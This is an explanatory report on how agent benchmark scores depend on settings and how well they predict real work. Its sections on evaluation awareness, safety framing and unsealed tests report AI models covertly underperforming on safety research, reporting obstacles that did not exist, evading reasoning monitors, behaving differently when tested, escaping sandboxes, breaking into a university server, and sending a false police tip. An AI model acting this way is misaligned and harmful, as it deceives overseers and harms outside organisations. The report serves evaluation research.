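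They also compared lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes to itself before acting. The higher setting improved accuracy in only 15 of 36 comparisons, roughly what chance would produce if the extra reasoning made no difference. But for the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether much more reasoning would help. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 did much better at high effort than it did at medium effort under tight limits on turns and spending.

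Developers now often publish cost beside accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, with both models at maximum effort, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. A user could buy about five attempts by Sol for the price of one by Astra, so Sol might score higher at equal cost on tasks where software can pick out a successful attempt. Dollar figures go out of date quickly, which is a reason to publish token counts as well. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release.

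### Memory and time limits

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processor time. The software that runs its container reserves an amount of each in advance and kills the container if it uses more than a set limit. If the reserved amount and the limit are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that was going well.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how container resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic's scores hadn't matched the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic had enforced the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed them temporarily. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, three of which appear in the table.

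| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Many of the attempts that no longer crashed still failed because the agent had not been close to a solution. Above three times the recommended amount, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The avoided crashes would explain less than half of that gain even if every one had become a success. The rest came from solutions that need a lot of memory.

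In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of Python libraries, which works with plenty of memory but crashes under a tight limit before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools. Raising the memory limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use little memory to models that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

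The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points, across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day but hasn't measured by how much. This is probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy.

Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's approach for version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores. Agents now run out of time or hit errors less often than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and attempts that exceed the output token limit.

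### Simulated customers and live websites

In a customer service test such as τ²-bench, the model that plays the customer is part of the environment. If the simulated customer gives every detail unprompted, the task is easier than if the agent has to ask. If it doesn't follow its instructions, a competent agent can fail. If such mistakes ruin 5% of conversations, even a perfect agent will pass only 95% of its attempts. Changing the model that plays the customer can therefore shift every agent's score. Real customers may also be vaguer or less patient than simulated ones, so only a comparison with real people can show which version is closer to actual service work.

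Access to live websites can raise or lower a score. In eight AssistantBench attempts, agents found the reference answer online, either in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. Sites also change, as some used in OSWorld's browser tasks did, so the same agent could score differently a year later. On AssistantBench and two science benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents ran into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed attempts, though some of these obstacles may not have caused the failure.

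### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better, which would raise its score on a test of conduct. It may also hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, which would lower its score.

The simplest measure is how often a model's output mentions that it might be in a test. In 2025, such comments appeared in about 13% of one set of tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found them in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from the later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. The rates for Claude and GPT aren't comparable, because they come from different tests.

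If a model writes less often that it is being tested, that does not prove it has become less aware of tests, because it can recognise a test without saying so. Such awareness becomes easier to miss if models learn to keep things out of their written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could evade software that monitors this reasoning.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic found patterns of activity in Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with ideas such as fake or suspicious content and had grown stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some tests it misbehaved more. This is better evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour than a count of how often the model voices suspicion, although suppressing the patterns may have changed other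 behaviour too. Even with the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

The newest models seem to be increasingly aware of being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of this more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The article also covers more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Some of that drop could be because Mythos 5.2 behaved well when it suspected a test. But Opus 5.5 voiced less suspicion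 and had almost the same rate, 3.3%, so awareness is probably not the main reason.

Evidence that awareness lowers scores on dangerous abilities is weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did slightly worse on some biology tests, so Mowshowitz infers that it was holding back. But one outside group found large improvements in biology, and another found a mix of gains and losses. Differences between the tests or ordinary measurement error could produce the same pattern.

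Training in graded environments may make models more aware of the circumstances of a task. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about these circumstances as reinforcement learning progressed, even when the training aimed only to improve their abilities.

### Work framed as safety research

The stated purpose of a task can also change a score. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work when a task was presented as AI safety research than when it was presented as research to make models more capable. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the experiment in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI prepared pairs of code repositories that worked identically and differed only in their names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The older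 GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. The table shows what remained of it as OpenAI left out more of the attempts.

| Attempts left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

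The last row links the shortfall to ethical doubts but doesn't prove that they caused it. Leaving out every attempt with a doubt also changes the mix of tasks, and Astra might have done worst on the tasks that provoke doubts even without having them. However, Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which also suggests that doubts played a part. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, for example to influence decisions about its release.

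The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that on certain tests, one training grader gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for openly refusing or doing the whole job. That would reward the behaviour directly, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

Framing and evaluation awareness are separate effects. An agent can believe a request is real and still do less because it finds the purpose dubious, or it can recognise a test and work normally. OpenAI's researchers first noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist in their own daily work. In records of such work, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to give less help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a test. In the experiment,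 both versions of each task were tests, so a general suspicion would have lowered both scores, though the safety version may have aroused more suspicion. A tester could separate the two effects by varying the framing and the realism of the setting independently.

### When a test isn't sealed

If an agent in a practice environment can reach real systems, it can harm outsiders, and its score may no longer measure what the designers intended. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that these incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed.

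The models had internet access because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the connection open, not because they had broken out. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These runs show that the models could attack real systems, but are poor evidence of whether they would do so knowingly.

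Anthropic's report of October 2026 covers a different kind of case, in which models were meant to use live websites and went too far. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run commands there, and finished its calculations.
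- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and describes most of the behaviour as working around a restriction instead of stopping. The police marked the tip as spam, but called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

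The university case shows that an open connection can also distort a score. A grader that checks only the final numbers would give Mythos Preview full marks, even though it got those numbers by breaking into a server.

After Claude bypassed safeguards, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions, a form of reward hacking. Scores from before and after the suspension may not be comparable if the tasks relied on live sites.

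Monitoring can also change scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. The score then depends partly on whether evaluators count the stopped task as a failure or exclude it from the results.

### What a score report must state

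A model's name may not identify what was tested. According to Help Net Security, when Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when they block a biology request, Opus 5 does. A score for Fable on such tasks could therefore include answers from an older model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies that host models replace the weights without notice, and others serve compressed versions under the same name.

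To repeat a test, another group would need at least the following information:

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, host, numerical precision, reasoning setting, and which safeguards were on |
| Scaffold | code version, prompts, tools and any worked examples |
| Budget | limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and the tokens actually used |
| Machine | reserved resources, the limit at which a container is killed, and how strictly the software enforces it |
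| Environment | benchmark version, list of tasks, dates of the runs, sites the agent could reach, and the model and instructions behind any simulated user |
| Grading | grader version, and how it counts crashes, refusals, blocked actions and cheating |
| Repetition | attempts per task and the margin of error |

An evaluation report should include repeated runs because identical settings can still give different results, as they did for Bjarnason and colleagues. Records of the agents' attempts are useful too. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, so that other researchers can look for shortcuts and faults that the scores don't show.

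Outside testers cannot control some conditions, such as how busy a company's servers are. Anthropic recommends running a test at several times and on several days to average out such effects. It also advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on an agent leaderboard until testers document and match their resource settings.

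## How well simulated tasks predict real work

Even a reproducible score may be a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a job. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Employers and forecasters mostly want to know about real work, so they need to compare simulated scores with results from outside the simulation.

### What a simulation leaves out

A maintainer of the Requests library who received the `b'GET'` bug report today might have to ask the user what the program was supposed to do, and remember, without any written record, which other projects depend on the old behaviour. Other maintainers might object to the fix, complaints might arrive months after its release, and the project might have to support the change for years. In the SWE-bench version, the agent gets only the bug report and the code. It has nobody to consult or persuade, the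 tests determine within minutes whether its fix passes, and nobody ever depends on the change.

Designers have practical reasons for these omissions. A program can't easily grade responses to an ambiguous request, and nobody can reset a customer's trust. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the need for mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Some environments, such as τ²-bench with its simulated customers, restore part of the difficulty. Training on more environments helps agents in unfamiliar ones, but the studies that found this measured it on other benchmarks.

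Simulations also leave out the help an agent can get at work, where it can ask a question, hear from a reviewer what is wrong and try again. A simulated score can therefore be too low as well as too high, and only measurements of real work can show which.

### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

In March, METR (2026) published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR didn't tell them who had written which patch.

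On average, the models' patches passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged them on only about 21%, a little over a third of those that passed. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. Reviewers evidently differ in taste, and standards may have changed. METR allows for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which reduces the average gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24.

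The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 human fixes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the adjusted gap could be roughly 18 to 30 points. Even 18 points is much larger than the differences between leading agents on the benchmark.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-4 Turbo's fix for Requests had this kind of fault, because it ignored an existing conversion function. As the models improved, more of their failures were of this milder kind. For example, much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was from patches that failed the tests to patches whose only faults were in style.

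METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 tasks, and they wanted to merge a failing patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so this result need not conflict with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the tasks in Verified are flawed, many because their tests are too strict.

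The study has other limits. Each agent had one try and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, though METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The results suggest that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that set records when they came out. Models released since the study could do better or worse.

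### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's trials measured how long developers took to finish their work, because a patch that needs repair can still save time and one that passes review can take too long to check. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, leading models could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so someone relying on the benchmark would have expected the tools to save time.

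That result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, which covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Another 47 developers, from a wider range of projects, took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

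METR considers these estimates too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had told them to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

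*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of larger gains in the same data. Across the whole sample, AI sped up the work by 6%. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had expected to take much less time with AI, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated gain. The 25% is probably inflated, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck. The 12% excludes tasks that developers withheld from the experiment.

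People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in earlier research had overestimated the benefit. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that its newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR called this very weak evidence.

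None of these measurements gives a reliable figure for late 2026, but the trials show that an agent's benchmark score can't be converted directly into time saved. The CORE-Bench experiment, in which people without an agent took about twice as long, found a larger benefit than either developer trial, but its agent mostly worked alone on tasks with a clear answer.

### Paid projects

Other researchers test agents on work that a client has already paid a person to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's.

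When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of its freelance projects. That autumn, the best models solved about three quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because few of the freelance projects resemble a bug fix, but the gap shows that a high score on one kind of work guarantees little about performance on another.

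Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable's score is about six points, so chance can't explain its lead or the rise since 2025. Fable 5.2 matches a professional on about two in five of these projects, nearly all of which agents failed in 2025.

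The index still leaves out much of a freelancer's job. It excludes projects that depend on talking with the client or working in a team, so an agent never has to find out that the client wanted something different from the brief. But the agent also can't show a draft and correct it, as a freelancer often would. The score also counts every project equally, whatever the client paid.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work more broadly. Professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's result with the human one without knowing which was which. In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

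In autumn 2025, the best agents matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on only one in forty of the freelance projects. GDPval's tasks are mostly shorter, and the result is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation, which language models produce well. A freelance project might require an animated film or a building plan. Like the long travel-itinerary prompt that Kan and colleagues criticised, GDPval's prompts also supply the relevant background, so the model doesn't have to find it. Taking tasks from real jobs is therefore not enough to make a score representative of those jobs, because the score can change greatly with which tasks the researchers choose and how much they prepare for the agent.

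Blind comparison has weaknesses too. In GDPval, professionals judging the same pair of results agreed only about 71% of the time. A count of wins and ties also wouldn't reflect the size of a model's errors, and a model that usually wins could still make an occasional error that costs its employer more than all its good work saved.

### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies can observe agents doing real work instead of tasks designed as tests. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to read records of its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

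A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than a reader might expect from METR's benchmark. The best public model on that benchmark has a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, but OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

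Success also depended heavily on the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's update with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
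| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

A single average is a poor guide to how well an agent would do a particular job, because success rates vary by type of task. At the rates in the table, an agent would complete 68% of someone's tasks if four fifths were monitoring training runs and the rest were writing code to serve models, and 36% if those proportions were reversed. The table doesn't show that one kind of work is inherently harder, since some categories may contain longer tasks than others.

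According to the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. A success rate for unattended work therefore leaves out much of what researchers get from their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents, but the results suggest that an agent that fails half its longer tasks can still be very useful.

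Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length in October. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI was automating some components of the company's research but had not significantly accelerated it as a whole. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

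METR's study of Anthropic reached a different conclusion from Google's. It estimates that the company recently accelerated to 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate, and attributes most of that acceleration to AI's help. But this estimate relies on an index of tasks that software can easily check, and METR warns that it could exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae also reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

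### A thirtyfold gap

Naam uses the company records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. In the records, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that METR's benchmark would give comparable models lengths of about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam extrapolates the nine and six hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 15 times as long as 16 minutes. Newer models would probably have longer horizons, so the true gap at 80% could well be larger than fifteenfold, but the figure of 33 depends on the five-point rule continuing to hold.

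The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. The rough estimates below come from fitting METR's curve, which relates success to task length, to OpenAI's two success rates for each month. The task lengths used are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
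| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The gap is much smaller at 50% success than at 80%, with METR's 27 hours about 12 times the October figure. The 50% horizon in the records also doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months that METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's claim that real performance at that level is falling further behind the forecasts. Two success rates per month is little data for fitting a curve, though, and the 80% figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it was fitted to.

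METR's time horizon and OpenAI's classifier may measure different people's time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon, timed people who had expertise in the relevant field but were new to the particular project. Naam notes that someone who knew the project well might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take one of the company's own researchers, its 16 minutes could correspond to 160 on METR's scale. The gap at 80% would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, and the gap at 50% would almost disappear. However, a factor of ten is the largest plausible correction, and OpenAI's September post describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take. If the classifier estimates a newcomer's time, no correction is needed. Timing OpenAI's researchers on the same tasks would resolve this, but nobody seems to have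 done so.

**Which tasks people delegate.** Researchers choose what to give an agent, and their choices change as the agent improves. Infobae quotes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in success since March may come from such changes. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, success would rise even if the agents didn't improve. If they became more ambitious, success could stall while the agents got better. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which favours the second possibility, though longer tasks aren't necessarily harder. The delegated tasks are therefore not a random sample of a researcher's work. Neither are METR's, because it can only use tasks that someone has been able to specify and grade.

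Benchmark designers try to remove every ambiguous or impossible task. In real work, researchers sometimes make unclear or impossible requests, and the agent's tools sometimes break. The resulting failures have little to do with a task's length, and they lower the 80% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time) much more than the 50% horizon.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours on clear tasks and its chance of success falls with length as in METR's formula with $\beta=1$. Its 80% horizon is then one hour. Now suppose one request in ten fails whatever its length, because nobody could tell what the researcher wanted. The agent's overall success rate on tasks of length $t$ hours becomes

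$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1+t/4}.$$

The agent's success rate is now 50% on 3.2-hour tasks and 80% on half-hour tasks, so the unclear requests have cut its 50% horizon by a fifth and its 80% horizon by half. If one request in five were impossible to fulfill, the agent couldn't reach 80% at any task length.

Naam's 16-minute figure already adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for tool errors, which makes it higher than the figure OpenAI's records give directly. He reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. The adjustment is difficult because an unclear request can still be a fair task, since a good colleague would ask what the researcher meant or work it out from context. Removing every unclear request would limit the measure to how well agents carry out clear instructions. But some of these requests are impossible for anyone to fulfil, and agents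 shouldn't be blamed for failing them.

Naam's main point holds despite these objections. A manager who read nine hours on a benchmark-based chart and gave agents nine-hour research tasks would find that they finished fewer than 80% of them. But the factor of 33 combines the benchmark's error with differences in who timed the tasks, which requests were counted and which success rate was chosen, and no one has yet separated these effects. The records come from only two companies, and an AI estimated the lengths of OpenAI's tasks, so the figure could be quite different in other kinds of work.

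### Work that needs judgement

In programming and optimisation, an agent can run a program or watch a number rise, then use that feedback to change its approach as it works. Research also involves decisions whose quality may not become clear for months, such as which experiment to run.

In METR's November 2026 tests, models did less well on tasks that are hard for software to score, such as designing new tests of AI ability, than on tasks that software could score. This evidence is in some respects weaker than a benchmark score, because people have to judge the results, their standards may differ, and a handful of tasks can't represent research judgement in general. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so a failure in November 2026 doesn't establish a lasting limit.

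OpenAI's researchers describe a similar pattern in their own work. Infobae reports that those who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas and models with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the Codex agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights, and another said that their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers responsible for later stages of training and for safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

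The researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking. Such accounts depend on memory, and people may tend to credit themselves. But the accounts match METR's tests on where models are weakest, and the change between the two Astra models suggests the weakness may be shrinking. One researcher told OpenAI they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

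### The right order and the wrong amount

A benchmark can rank agents correctly and still mislead people about how much work those agents can do. Lewis argues that no test of AI has units of equal size, but accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how many readers treat METR's chart as a sign that models will soon replace a large share of office workers.

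Consider a developer who needs an hour to fix a bug by hand. Giving the task to an agent and reviewing its patch takes 15 minutes, and if the patch is unacceptable the developer has to start again. If the chance of an acceptable patch is $a$, the expected time in minutes is

$$15+60(1-a).$$

The agent saves time only if $a$ is above 25%. Two agents might pass 40% and 80% of a benchmark's tasks, but reviewers might accept only half of the passing patches.

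| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 40% | 80% |
| Expected time if every pass were acceptable | 51 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Share of tasks with an acceptable patch | 20% | 40% |
| Actual expected time | 63 minutes | 51 minutes |

The benchmark ranks the agents correctly, but its scores, taken at face value, overstate how much the agents help. The stronger agent saves 15% of the developer's time, when a reader would expect more than half from its score. The weaker one, which a reader would also expect to save time, slows the developer down. That slowdown resembles the result of METR's early 2025 trial, although many other things also affected how long the developers in that trial took. Both agents would do better than in the table if the developer could repair a rejected patch instead of starting again.

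A benchmark ranks agents reliably only if the things it omits affect them all about equally. In METR's patch study, GPT-5 passed the tests on one more task than Claude Opus 4, but wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models did. A team that cares about code quality could reasonably prefer Opus 4. A larger lead on the tests is less likely to be overturned in this way.

The relationship between score and usefulness can also change as agents improve. In the example, an agent whose acceptance rate rises from 5% to 25% still saves no time, but a further rise to 45% saves 12 minutes per task. Benchmark scores could rise for years without benefiting the developer before further gains start to save time. An employer can find out whether agents would save it time by giving them a sample of its own tasks and recording how often it accepts the results and how long the reviews take.
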